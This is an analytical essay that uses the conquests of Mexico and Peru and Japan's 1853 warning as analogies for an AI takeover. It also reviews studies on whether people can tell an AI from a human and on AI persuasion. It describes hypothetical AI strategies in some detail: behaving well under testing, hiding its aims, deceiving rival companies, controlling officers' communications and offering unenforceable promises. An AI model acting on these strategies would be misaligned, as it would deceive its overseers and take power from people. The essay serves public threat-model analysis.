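Atahualpa knew very little about the Spaniards when he walked into Pizarro's ambush. People today know far more about AI, but how much this protects them depends on what they would know in a particular case. They might know that they are dealing with an AI, which AI it is and whom it serves, what it wants, or that it is seizing power.

Someone can know one of these things without knowing the others. A person who uses a chatbot every day knows that it is an AI and usually knows which company runs it. But the chatbot's answers don't reveal whether it is misaligned, because a misaligned system could give the same helpful answers until it had a reason to stop. Its developer knows which system it is but may not know its goals either. Viewers of an election advertisement may know which campaign paid for it and whom the campaign wants them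 to vote for, without knowing that AI produced the pictures.

### The story that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods

Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, finds little evidence that the Aztecs ever seriously believed Cortés was the god Quetzalcoatl, as a familiar story has it. In that story, Quetzalcoatl had promised to return from the east, but she finds no meaningful evidence that anyone told a story about his return before the conquest. If the Aztecs did believe Cortés was a god, they were wrong about what kind of beings had arrived.

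Cortés never wrote that anyone had taken him for a god. Francisco López de Gómara, his former chaplain, was one of the first to make the claim in print, in his 1552 history of the conquest, and he had never been to the Americas. The parts of the story that people took Cortés for the god Quetzalcoatl first came together in the 1560s in the Florentine Codex, a history that Nahua students compiled under a Franciscan friar. The story also fits the events badly. Cholula was the one city in the empire where Quetzalcoatl was a prominent god, and it was the only one to organise an attack on Cortés as he marched to the capital.

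The Nahuas called the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god". Townsend argues that the word could also mean a powerful being, or a person who played the part of a god in a ceremony. The Nahuas normally described people by their city or their social role, and the newcomers had neither, so they needed another word. Once Cortés ruled them, their texts referred to him as *tlatoani*, the usual word for a king.

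Townsend and Restall explain the later story differently. Townsend notes that the students who worked on the codex were sons and grandsons of Tenochtitlan's elite. People might have blamed their families for not foreseeing the invasion, she says, and a story full of omens made it seem that their elders had known. According to the Native American news outlet ICT, Restall thinks the Church and its native allies invented the story, and that the scribes came from a group hostile to the Aztecs and were happy to make them look weak. On either account, the story is poor evidence of what anyone believed in 1519.

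### What Moctezuma found out

Moctezuma had lookouts watching the sea from 1517, when his people first sighted a Spanish ship. After Cortés landed, he sent painters to record the numbers of men, horses and boats. As the Spaniards marched inland, messengers brought him reports so often that some were arriving as others left. By most accounts, he learned before Cortés did that a second Spanish fleet had landed in 1520, and he told Cortés about it.

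Moctezuma knew that the Spaniards were foreigners, how many there were and, before long, how well they fought. He knew less about whom they served, because Cortés presented himself as an ambassador of the Spanish king. His hosts had little chance of discovering that Cortés was legally a traitor until the second fleet arrived, about five months after he entered Tenochtitlan.

Moctezuma also misjudged what the Spaniards wanted, or at least how much. He offered them annual tribute if they would turn back, which an Aztec conqueror would usually have accepted. He asked priests and sages from around the kingdom to search their books for anything about the strangers, but they found nothing. Only one man told him anything useful. He said that the first explorers had come to scout a route and that others would follow.

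Restall, quoted by Rotondi, thinks Moctezuma's confidence in his own authority kept him from seeing the full extent of the threat. Townsend thinks Moctezuma did see the danger. He had apparently tried at least twice to have the Spaniards killed while they were still far away, and he let them into the city because he knew they won battles in the open. Even a victory near the capital would have killed so many people that his subjects might have stopped obeying him. If she is right, the Aztecs' problem was partly that they had no good way to act on the good information they had.

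The Spaniards learned about the Aztecs faster than the Aztecs could learn about Spain. Cortés's translators told him which cities resented paying tribute. By July 1520, more than a year before Tenochtitlan fell, the German artist Albrecht Dürer was admiring Aztec treasures at an exhibition in Brussels. No Aztec could have gone to Europe to see what the Spaniards had left behind, or to the Caribbean to see what they had done there.

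Better knowledge of the Spaniards is more likely to have saved the Aztecs from Cortés than from everyone who might have followed him. Townsend thinks that Europeans were bound to defeat the Aztecs eventually, because of European technology and the ships that kept bringing reinforcements. Kokotajlo once guessed that if the Aztecs had spent twenty years secretly watching Spain and its Caribbean colonies, they would have crushed Cortés and much larger expeditions after him. In late 1519 Cortés had a few hundred Spaniards on an island, where they relied on the inhabitants for food. A ruler who knew what had happened in the Caribbean could have attacked them there, but his people would still have been unable to make steel or cross the ocean.

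### The Incas and the ambush at Cajamarca

Peru is the stronger example of a defeat that ignorance helped to cause. The Spaniards began conquering Panama in 1510, only about 600 miles from the Inca empire's northern border, yet the Incas seem not to have heard of them until Pizarro first landed in 1527, according to the excerpt from Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* that PBS published. According to a textbook chapter, Macmillan's *The Fall of the Incas*, they had slightly more warning, because the emperor Huayna Capac heard of foreigners to the north before he died and expected them to come south. His sons would still not have learned from this how Cortés had treated Moctezuma.

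Atahualpa tried to find out about the Spaniards. His envoy spent two days with them on their march from the coast, saw them at their most disorganised, and reported that they were not fighting men and that he could tie them all up with 200 men. Atahualpa's demand for compensation at Cajamarca shows that he also knew they had robbed and killed people on their way.

Atahualpa seems to have misunderstood the Spaniards' purpose. Covey (2019), in *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, argues that Pizarro's ambush was a violent betrayal of ongoing diplomacy rather than a battle. The day before, Pizarro's men visited Atahualpa's camp with gifts and an offer to fight his enemies. Atahualpa gave them maize beer, which by Inca custom meant that they were now his subjects. He then went to Cajamarca to confirm the relationship.

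Diamond writes that Pizarro modelled the ambush on what Cortés had done, and attributes the difference between what the Spaniards and the Incas knew to writing. One reader of Kokotajlo's talk on the conquistadors doubted that writing was so important, because Pizarro couldn't read, the Aztecs had writing and still lost their ruler, and the Incas knew what deception was. The reader preferred Kokotajlo's explanation that the Spaniards had more experience of such encounters. Covey writes that Spaniards had long captured noblemen for ransom. They had taken the king of France prisoner at Pavia in 1525, and Habsburg soldiers had taken the pope in 1527. So Pizarro could have thought of the plan without Cortés, but an Inca ruler who had heard about Moctezuma would have had good reason not to meet Pizarro.

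Covey also argues that the Spaniards didn't think they had conquered an empire that day. They thought they had a valuable hostage and wanted gold for him. If Covey is right, nobody at Cajamarca could have known that a takeover was under way, because the conquest resulted from decisions Pizarro had not yet made. An AI might likewise gain money, access and influence while doing ordinary work, and only later decide to use them against people. Anyone who examined its plans before then would have found none for a takeover.

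### Japan had a warning

Japan's shogunate, the military government in Edo (now Tokyo), had a year's notice before a foreign fleet arrived in 1853. It had restricted contact with foreigners for more than two centuries, but it still received news from abroad. In 1641 the Dutch East India Company took on the task of reporting foreign news from Nagasaki, especially any Spanish or Portuguese plan to attack Japan, according to Matsukata's *From the Threat of Roman Catholicism to the Shadow of Western Imperialism*.

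In July 1852 a new Dutch representative brought a letter warning that the Americans were preparing an expedition. Officials in Nagasaki refused to accept it. The shogunate took it in September on condition that the Dutch expected no answer, and in November declared the matter closed. Its officials suspected a British plot. They couldn't see why the Dutch would give this advice unselfishly, since Dutch traders had the most to lose if Japan opened its ports to competitors. The Dutch had also been wrong before. According to Japan Today's *Commodore Perry's black ships deliver a letter to Japan in July 1853*, they had reported fourteen years earlier that British ships were coming, and none appeared. Accounts differ on how seriously officials took the new warning.

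Commodore Matthew Perry reached Edo Bay on 8 July 1853 with four warships and demanded that Japan accept a letter from the American president. The local governor reported that his defences could not stop the Americans by force. After Perry left, promising to return, the shogunate asked the regional lords what to do. Of 61 known replies, 19 favoured accepting the demands and 19 opposed doing so. The government hurriedly built coastal forts and ordered seven warships from the Dutch, although it had no trained crews for them.

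Perry came back with a larger fleet, and in March 1854 the shogunate agreed to a treaty that let American ships use two ports under certain conditions but did not allow trade. Columbia University's statement that the shogunate gave in to all the American demands is therefore a little too strong. Japan also kept its ruler and its independence, but the Dutch warning had little to do with that, since Perry wanted a treaty, not conquest. The shogunate knew from the warning who was coming, but a year was too short to build a navy, and officials spent much of it wondering why the Dutch had told them.

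### How far forewarning helps today

People who have read about Cajamarca know that an offer of help can precede an attack. They have also read detailed arguments that an AI might have goals of its own, behave well during testing and wait for a chance to act on them. A government that received unusually good advice from an AI system would already be familiar with the idea that the system might have its own reasons for giving it. The Incas had no comparable warnings, which contributed to Atahualpa's capture.

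But a general warning doesn't identify which system to worry about or when to act. Pizarro's plan resembled something Cortés had already done, so an account of what Cortés did would have exposed it. An AI's first serious attempt to gain power may not closely resemble any past event.

People may also be suspicious of warnings about AI, as they were of the Dutch. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for companies that sell it, so listeners can reasonably wonder whether their warnings are also advertising or an attempt to burden competitors. A few wrong predictions of disaster would make the next one easier to dismiss, even if it were correct.

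Pizarro knew about the conquest of Mexico, but Atahualpa did not. Today people and AI systems share this kind of knowledge, because developers train language models on large collections of text that include histories of the conquests and discussions of AI takeover. A misaligned AI could therefore know which behaviour people had learned to fear, and avoid it.

### How well people recognise an AI

Cortés and Pizarro could lie about their intentions, but the Aztecs and Incas could see that the Spaniards were foreigners. Someone reading a message on a screen may not know whether its author is human, so an AI could pass for a person.

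Researchers often study whether people can tell an AI from a person with versions of the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge holds a written conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports the results of an online version. Judges identified the best version of OpenAI's GPT-4 as human in 49.7 percent of games. They identified actual humans as human in only 66 percent, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, as human in 22 percent.

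In 2025 the same researchers reported a harder test, in which each judge talked for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time and then had to choose the human. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges judged it to be the human 73 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent without the persona. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones attributes the success to prompts that let models imitate people's tone, humour and fallibility.

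Working with AIs doesn't seem to make them easier to tell from humans. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), 786 people worked on a task by text in groups of three, some of which included one or two AI agents, and then judged whether each teammate was human. The researchers scored their ability to tell the difference using *d′*, a statistic that is zero for someone who is only guessing. The score was 0.117, and the margin of error included zero. With equal numbers of humans and AIs, an unbiased judge with that score would be right about 52 percent of the time.

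People often suspect that they are dealing with an AI when they are not. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), between 61 and 66 percent of participants in each condition thought an AI had joined their online discussion. The figure was 61 percent in the condition with no AI.

Human judges have done better in other experiments. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), a small study, people distinguished AI systems from humans with 72 percent accuracy. The systems' messages were more than three times as long as the human ones, a clue that is easy to notice and probably easy to remove.

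An accuracy of 72 percent is also less useful than it sounds if few messages come from AI. Suppose AI writes 50 of every 1,000 messages and a reader judges 72 percent of each kind correctly. The reader will catch 36 AI messages and wrongly suspect 266 human ones, so only about one suspicion in eight will be right.

Speech and video have been harder to fake. None of the speech systems tested in *Human or Machine?* (2026) passed as human, whereas listeners correctly identified up to 87 percent of real English conversations. After live calls with an AI agent for *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), some participants said they had recognised it within seconds by its face, voice or slow replies, while others never noticed it was an AI. Later systems may not have these weaknesses.

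Practice might help people recognize an AI. Jones and Bergen found in 2023 that people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at spotting them. *Human or Machine?* likewise found that experience mattered more than demographic background. But the study of teams found no group of participants who could reliably tell whether they were dealing with an AI, so experience may be less useful against systems that make fewer obvious mistakes.

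Outside the laboratory, people often have to tell an AI from a human without being prompted. In a survey for *RealityTest* (2026), 301 of 503 people in the UK recalled having been unsure which they were dealing with. Asking the other party settles little, because an AI could give the same reassurance as a human. *Are you an AI?* (2026) examined 1,157 conversations in which clients of a crisis line suspected that their counsellor was an AI. The share of such conversations rose from 0.8 percent in June 2024 to 2.6 percent in March 2025. Counsellors offered reassurance in 975 of the 1,157 conversations, and in 534 of those the client became less suspicious.

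### Messages under a person's own name

Some AI agents now write from accounts that belong to real people. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can send email and make purchases through accounts their user connects. OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month on 2 December 2026, Fortune reported. Someone who gets an email from such an account may see only the name of a person they trust and assume that person wrote it. That mistake may be harmless if the agent is following its user's instructions, but if the agent is misaligned, the recipient is also wrong about whose purposes the message serves.

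People who know the user well may notice that they are dealing with an AI. In *Who are you?* (2026), an AI system imitated particular individuals, and their close friends could detect it because something about its wording felt wrong. However, the friends knew they were looking for an impostor, and the researchers expect people in ordinary conversation to be easier to fool. Colleagues and officials who have exchanged only a few formal emails with the user would have less of the user's writing to compare with the AI's.

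### Labels and disclosure rules

Governments can require people to disclose their use of AI, but many people have a reason not to. By 11 October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 US midterm campaign videos made at least partly with AI. Fortune reported that more than 70 percent of them did not disclose it. The true share may be higher, because undisclosed AI is easier to miss than labelled AI. Some campaigns only wanted a cheap replacement for stock footage, while others made deepfakes of their opponents.

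In the European Union, the AI Act's main transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers must design AI systems so that people who interact directly with them learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must generally disclose it. Providers must also mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, though a deal EU lawmakers reached in May 2026 gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Since 2019, California law has prohibited using bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

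These rules fit a company's customer service chatbot better than an agent that sends emails from someone's account. It is debatable whether the recipient of such an email is "interacting directly" with an AI system in the Act's sense. A misaligned AI, or a human ally who wanted to hide its role, might also ignore the rules. If most lawful systems identify themselves, people may become more likely to assume that an unlabelled message comes from a human.

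Even an honest label may not make people more cautious. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans, who each read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some saw a label saying that an expert AI had written it, others saw one saying that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the labels made no significant difference to this, although nearly 95 percent of those who saw one believed it. The messages concerned matters such as whether colleges should pay student athletes, and people might be more wary if an AI asked them for money, passwords or military support.

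An AI seeking allies may not need to hide what it is. In Kokotajlo's scenario of a war between human factions, the faction that takes an AI's advice knows from the start that it is dealing with an AI, and probably knows which company built it. A label could warn the faction about the AI's aims only if someone had already discovered them, and the developers of a misaligned system may know no more about its aims than its users do.

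## Why people would ally with an AI, and on what terms

Tlaxcala helped the conquistadors win without knowing what a Spanish victory would lead to. Its leaders disagreed about the alliance from the beginning, and later generations spent decades demanding rewards for it. The Tlaxcalans' reasons for joining, and what they got in return, suggest how an AI might find human allies and what those allies could expect.

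### Why Tlaxcala joined Cortés

In 1519 Aztec territory surrounded Tlaxcala. The two states had fought for decades, and the Aztecs had restricted Tlaxcala's trade. According to Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Tlaxcala*, the Tlaxcalans had no salt and no cotton for clothes, although there were salt lakes nearby. But the embargo may not have been complete, because the archaeologist David Carballo reports in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that pottery from Tlaxcala's northern frontier shows close links with the commercial networks of the time.

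Tlaxcala fought the Spaniards before joining them. In El País' *Andrea Martinez Baracs, historian*, Martínez Baracs explains that the Tlaxcalans were trying to avoid both defeat and the sacking of their city. The Aztecs had never beaten them, and the Tlaxcalans insisted that the Spaniards hadn't either. Martínez Baracs says the Tlaxcalans entered a real alliance and were also subordinate from the start.

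Cortés offered Tlaxcala help against an old enemy and an end to its damaging war with him. A new AI system could offer help by showing that its advice was useful. Offering peace would be much harder, because it would have no army whose attacks people wanted to stop. It might be able to blackmail individuals, but few governments would start out afraid of it.

Tlaxcala's leaders disagreed about the alliance. According to UT Libraries, the elder Xicoténcatl, one of the rulers, and Maxixcatzin supported it, but Xicoténcatl's son, who commanded the warriors, opposed it. According to TheCollector, a popular history site, the son suspected that the Spaniards were using his people and did not intend to share the wealth or land they conquered.

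Tlaxcala's leaders could have changed sides in the summer of 1520, when the Aztecs asked them to turn on the defeated Spaniards. The offer included an end to the embargo on Tlaxcala. Mexico News Daily's *Tlaxcala's role in the Conquest led to ongoing cultural repercussions* notes that the leaders debated the offer before refusing it. By then they knew the Spaniards could lose. The younger Xicoténcatl deserted the campaign in the spring of 1521. Tlaxcala's council condemned him and Cortés had him hanged, yet the alliance held. At least one Tlaxcalan leader had foreseen betrayal but failed to persuade the others.

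### Why betrayal may not have seemed so dangerous

Carballo's explanation is that the allies expected a familiar kind of empire. In central Mexico, a victorious city taxed the cities it defeated but did not try to control their politics, religion or economy. Spain was beginning to impose much more direct rule. If the Tlaxcalans judged the Spaniards by local custom, the worst they expected was probably a new overlord who wanted tribute.

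*Indian Conquistadors* (Matthew and Oudijk 2007), a collection of essays on the Spaniards' native allies, gives some support to this explanation. Its introduction points out that Nahuatl writers could describe a state as conquered, or even destroyed, when it had lost only its sovereignty. People thought of the state as continuing as long as its royal family and system of rule survived.

The Spaniards also seemed strong enough to change the outcome of a war but too few to govern millions of people. These two impressions were in tension, because the better the Spaniards fought, the more dangerous they would be once the Aztecs were gone. But Tlaxcala had lived with the Aztec danger for generations, while the danger from Spain was new and uncertain.

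Later Tlaxcalan accounts do not reliably show what the council thought. Carballo explains that Tlaxcalans presented themselves as steadfastly loyal to Spain because this helped them negotiate with the crown. One of their illustrated histories shows local people greeting Cortés with turkeys and other food, but the Huamantla Map, which Otomi people from the same region painted, shows Spaniards on horseback cutting off people's heads.

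A government that came to depend on an AI could make a mistake like the one Carballo describes. New technologies have often moved power from some people to others, but never away from people altogether. Leaders who reasoned from that record might expect, at worst, to become too dependent on the company that supplied the AI. If the AI itself was seeking power, they would be unprepared for the risk of losing power to it.

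### Who was using whom

Restall and other historians stress that local states had their own plans for the Spaniards. In a chapter of *Indian Conquistadors*, Restall and Michel Oudijk argue that the Spaniards nominally led their allies but depended on them completely. Near the coast, before the war with the Aztecs began, Cortés had 2,000 native soldiers, about five times as many as his own men. Native people also carried the Spaniards' baggage, found their food and warned them of ambushes.

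Some allies fought wars that no Spaniard directed. In 1584 the ruler of Tepexi, a town in what is now the state of Puebla, asked the crown to exempt him from tribute because of his grandfather's services. He claimed his grandfather had sworn loyalty to Cortés, received a lance, a sword and the title of captain, and then gone south and conquered as many as twenty towns before Tenochtitlan fell. Neither Cortés nor Díaz mentions any of this. But Oudijk and Restall find the story credible, partly because about thirty witnesses supported it, many of them from the conquered towns. The crown granted the exemption in 1588.

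Other allies had little choice. The introduction to *Indian Conquistadors* notes that Spaniards took some native people in chains on later campaigns, and that others came from places where a Spaniard already had the right to their labour. The leaders of Xochimilco told the king that more than 1,100 of their warriors had left on such campaigns and that none had returned.

Local states could be right that they were using the Spaniards and still end up under Spanish rule. Tlaxcala wanted to destroy Aztec power, and it succeeded. Restall's account explains how a small force can recruit allies who don't share its aims, so it doesn't weaken the comparison with AI. A political faction that used an AI to win an election or a war might also get the victory it wanted, then find that it could no longer govern without the AI.

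### What Tlaxcala received

Kokotajlo wrote that the Spaniards later asserted control over their native allies "in violation of the treaties they had signed", but he later said he was unsure about this. There were probably no such treaties. In *Conquest, Capitulation, and Indian Treaties*, Gibson (1978) could not recall any written and signed Spanish treaty with Native Americans from the conquest era. The earliest he had found dated from 1784. After studying the supposed agreement between Cortés and Tlaxcala, he concluded that it had been greatly exaggerated, especially by the Tlaxcalans, who stood to benefit.

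Cortés may still have made promises aloud. Tlaxcalans later said that he offered them freedom from tribute, a share of the conquered land and an equal division of the spoils. Matthew and Oudijk's collection says that Spanish records contain little evidence of this, and that many other allies would have needed similar rewards. It is therefore fairer to say that the Tlaxcalans received much less than they believed Cortés had promised than to say that Spain broke a treaty.

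Tlaxcala became a semi-autonomous "Indian Republic" within the Spanish empire and kept a traditional form of government. The crown gave some nobles coats of arms and the right to carry weapons and wear Spanish dress. It also limited some of the labour and tribute the province owed, but the remaining obligations were heavy. Spaniards kept settling in Tlaxcala, and the Tlaxcalans seldom won when they went to court to remove them. By the end of the century their situation was much worse.

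The Tlaxcalans defended what they had by appealing to people with power over the settlers. Ocon argues in *La República de Los Indios* that strategic appeals to various colonial authorities preserved their autonomy. In 1584 they sent a delegation to King Philip II. One member, Don Zacarías de Santiago, came home with a coat of arms and other privileges for himself and his city, according to a study in Huber and Schwaller's *Beyond Cortés and Montezuma* (2025). Later documents describe him as a conquistador who greeted Cortés in 1519. This was impossible, but a record of service to Spain was valuable enough that people invented one for him.

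Spain also still needed Tlaxcalans seventy years after the conquest, so it was still making them offers. In 1560 the viceroy asked Tlaxcala for people to settle the dangerous northern frontier, and its council refused. When another viceroy asked in 1590, Tlaxcala sent about 1,500 men, women and children. This time there were written terms, which Gibson notes were formally titled *Capitulaciones*, a list of agreed conditions. The settlers were to have noble status, freedom from tribute, food for two years and towns separate from the Spaniards.

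### Promises that nothing can enforce

If an AI promised to share power after a takeover, its allies would have no obvious way to enforce the promise. They could withdraw their help before the takeover, but afterwards the AI might not need them, and by definition people could no longer remove it. An ally who foresaw this would have reason to refuse, even if the AI meant to keep its word, because a sincere promise would sound the same as an insincere one.

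A written promise would not solve the problem. Gibson describes the agreements that Muslim towns in Granada made when they submitted to the Spanish monarchs in the 1480s and early 1490s. These let the inhabitants keep their property, laws and religion, and pay no more tribute than before. Spain had revoked the agreements by the time Cortés and Pizarro set out.

The Tlaxcalans faced the same problem and joined Cortés anyway. A simple calculation shows why that could have been reasonable. Let *R* be the value to an ally of refusing, *K* the value of victory if the stronger partner keeps its promise, and *B* the value of victory if it breaks the promise. If the alliance is sure to win, joining is worthwhile when the chance that the partner keeps its promise is greater than

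(*R* − *B*) / (*K* − *B*).

Suppose Tlaxcala valued a kept promise at 100, continued war with the Aztecs at 30, and betrayal, which would mean paying tribute to a new overlord, at 20. It should have joined Cortés if it saw more than a 12.5 percent chance that he would keep his word. Suppose someone living comfortably today values a kept promise at 100 and their present life at 80, and thinks a treacherous AI would kill them, which they value at 0. They should join only if they see more than an 80 percent chance that the AI would keep its word. These numbers are invented, and the possibility of losing would raise both thresholds, but the contrast doesn't depend on the exact figures. An AI that wanted people to ally with it knowingly would do best with those who were already desperate, such as leaders losing a war or facing prison.

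Tlaxcala's treatment after the conquest is a poor guide to how an AI would treat its human allies after victory. Spain treated Tlaxcala better than many conquered places because it wanted more soldiers and settlers, and because the king had his own reasons to limit what the conquistadors took. An AI that had taken over would have no king above it to hear complaints, and it would value its allies' labour only until machines could replace them. This makes an alliance with an AI more dangerous than one with Cortés, but the danger would deter people only if they understood it before joining.

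### Allies who do not have to trust the AI

The problem of trust is most serious for a knowing ally, someone who realises that the AI is seeking power and expects a reward when it wins. This might be a dictator who wants to stay in office, or someone who believes that AI systems would govern better than people. An AI could tell knowing allies its whole plan, so they could do a lot for it, but they would also be the most dangerous recruits if they changed their minds and reported it.

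A paid helper needs to trust the AI much less. Someone might rent computers, open a company or deliver equipment for a client they have never met, and be paid as soon as the job is done, so it would matter little to them whether the client could keep a promise about the distant future. But people who work only for money may stop when the work becomes risky or another client pays more.

Some helpers are deceived about what their help is for. Gibson notes that in Peru, Pizarro told Atahualpa's followers he would support them against Huáscar's, and told Huáscar's followers the opposite. An AI could similarly tell two rival companies that it was working for each of them alone. If the companies discovered this by talking to each other, the AI might lose both as allies, although by then it might have gotten what it needed from their rivalry.

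Finally, a faction may believe that it controls the AI. It asks for no promise to share power because it thinks it already has the power and the AI is its tool. This resembles the view that Tlaxcala was using the Spaniards, but the Tlaxcalans knew that Cortés had aims of his own, whereas a faction might not think its AI has any.

An AI could get a lot of help without making anyone a credible promise, but helpers who don't know its plan can do only the part they are asked to do. Tlaxcala could send an army because it knew which enemy it was fighting. The nearest equivalent to Tlaxcala is a state that believes it controls the AI, since it can supply soldiers, money and territory while the AI conceals its aims.

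### A faction with an AI adviser

Kokotajlo's scenario of a war between human factions includes allies of this last kind. The winning side's AI advisers "somehow" end up in charge, and they use the people who obey them to put down rebellions by those who don't.

A faction might begin by consulting an AI because its advice improves the odds of winning. Officers would check each recommendation at first, but the checks take time and the recommendations are usually right, so the faction would start letting the AI choose targets, distribute supplies and perhaps recommend promotions. Each decision to rely on it further may be sensible, since a commander who insisted on checking everything might lose to one who did not.

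The word "somehow" leaves the difficult step unexplained. When the war ends, the leaders can order everyone to stop following the AI, which has no soldiers of its own and keeps power only if enough people continue to obey it. Kokotajlo's idea that people obey whoever they expect others to obey suggests how this could happen. An officer who doubted the AI might still carry out its orders if every colleague seemed likely to, especially if the AI also controlled the messages officers could use to find out what others thought.

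Tlaxcala was in a stronger position than such a faction because it had its own commanders and warriors, who could march home. A faction whose maps, orders and supply lists all came from an AI might have no working army without it. But the faction could avoid this by keeping human staff who practised doing the work themselves, or by using different AI systems to check one another. The scenario is therefore most plausible when competition is so intense that the faction thinks it has to skip these precautions.

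In his talk on the conquistadors, Kokotajlo said that an AI takeover would realistically be mostly non-military. A company that let an AI run its business to keep up with competitors, or a party that let one run its campaigns, could lose control in a similar way. However, a single company would give the AI much less power than a state would.

### When several AIs want human support

People might get better terms if more than one AI needed them. In *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* (2024), the economist James Miller considers rival AIs that compete for human support. Tlaxcala briefly had this kind of bargaining power in 1520, when both the Aztecs and Cortés wanted its army.

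Competition among AIs could also make their promises more credible. If one AI cheated its allies, they could switch to another, and people elsewhere would learn not to trust the first. This protection would end if one AI defeated the others or if they agreed to divide power, because human support would then lose its value. Tlaxcala kept some bargaining power for a time after the Aztecs fell because Spaniards continued to disagree among themselves, and the crown could side with Tlaxcala against the settlers.

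Rival AIs might also divide people more deeply than one AI could. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, use game theory to show why division is harmful. They model a conflict over AI that replaces people's jobs, not an AI that recruits allies, but the mathematics applies to any divided defence.

In the simplest version of their model, the defenders' strength is split equally into *m* parts, and the attackers' into *n* parts. The attackers have *s* times the defenders' total strength. The two sides fight a series of battles, one part against one part, and the odds in each battle match the strengths of the parts that meet. Each battle moves the front line by one step, until one side has lost everything. With *r* = *sm*/*n*, the defenders' chance of winning the whole conflict is

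*q* = (1 − *r*<sup>*m*</sup>) / (1 − *r*<sup>*m*+*n*</sup>),

provided that *r* is not 1.

If the attackers are united and twice as strong as the defenders, the defenders have a 33 percent chance of winning when united, 24 percent when split into two parts, and 12.5 percent when split into four. Uniting four parts therefore raises their chance by about 21 percentage points. In the model, each part should agree to unite only if it would give up less than this gain multiplied by what victory would be worth to it, or about a fifth of that value.

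Tlaxcala had little reason to contribute to defeating the Spaniards, since a victory would have left it surrounded by the Aztecs again. Park and Tegmark's model allows for such cases, in which members would be worse off if their own side won. The people most likely to help an AI against other people may be those who expect little from a human victory. The model probably understates the danger, because its defeated members drop out, whereas many of the towns that Cortés defeated went on to fight for him.

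### How well AI persuades people

An AI without an army would have to rely heavily on persuasion, and current systems are already very good at it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter because people gave up something of their own instead of only reporting a new opinion.

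Giving to charity is a small, legal act that most people approve of. Someone who helped an AI seize power might risk their career, their freedom or their life, and the experiment did not measure whether AI could persuade anyone to take such risks. The donors also did not have to trust the AI to reward them later.

An AI seems to have much less influence when it has to hide its attempts to persuade. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

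This result suggests that an AI would find it hard to win supporters without anyone noticing. A change of 1 point could still decide a very close election if the same system talked to most voters, but it would not produce a loyal following. The experiment covered a single policy, which people may not have raised often, so other kinds of hidden influence could be stronger. An AI could also conceal only its final aim and argue openly for something else, such as a war that would make its faction depend on it. The 21-point figure is probably the better guide to that case, though it also measures opinions rather than willingness to fight.

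### Attachment to AI systems

People may help someone out of affection, not only because they have been persuaded on a particular question. A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, reported by 404 Media in November 2026, found that 33 percent had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, although we can't tell from the survey whether AI made them lonely or lonely people turned to AI. About 93 percent of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most would have someone else to consult if an AI asked for something strange.

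Some users have already campaigned to keep an AI system available. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users attached to GPT-4o protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI withdrew the model again in February 2026, despite further protests. It said that only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day.

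These protests come closer to an alliance than survey answers do, because people acted together on an AI system's behalf and at first got what they wanted. There is no evidence that the model organised them. But the protesters were customers asking a company to keep a product, and many may have cared more about their own routines than about the model. Signing a petition takes little effort, and the second protest failed. People who are attached to an AI might object when its developer withdraws it, but nothing in the episode suggests that they would use force or break the law.

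### Giving AI power on purpose

An AI would need fewer allies if people decided to hand it power. On 25 November 2026, Axios reported that some employees of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Axios also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

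Newsweek reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

Even if Axios described the employees' views correctly, people can want a well-behaved AI to make decisions without wanting to help a misaligned one. But supporters of a handover might mistake a misaligned AI for a well-behaved one. They would then be unusually valuable allies to it, because they would already work with it and would see no reason to hide their support or demand a reward.

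Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is clear for a single car journey, but less so for a government that lets AI draft its budgets, assess its intelligence reports and choose its military targets. Officials could approve each task separately and keep the legal right to overrule the AI, yet gradually lose the staff and knowledge they would need to make the decisions themselves.

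## Whether humans could monitor an AI and shut it down

A government that keeps the right to overrule an AI still has to know when to use that right and be able to make the AI stop. People today seem much better able to do both than the Aztecs were. Moctezuma's messengers could count Cortés's horses but could not tell him what Cortés was planning, and no order from Moctezuma would have made the Spaniards go home. Developers can log everything an AI does and, with many current systems, read the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If they find something alarming, they can retrain the system, delete it or cut the power to the computers that run it.

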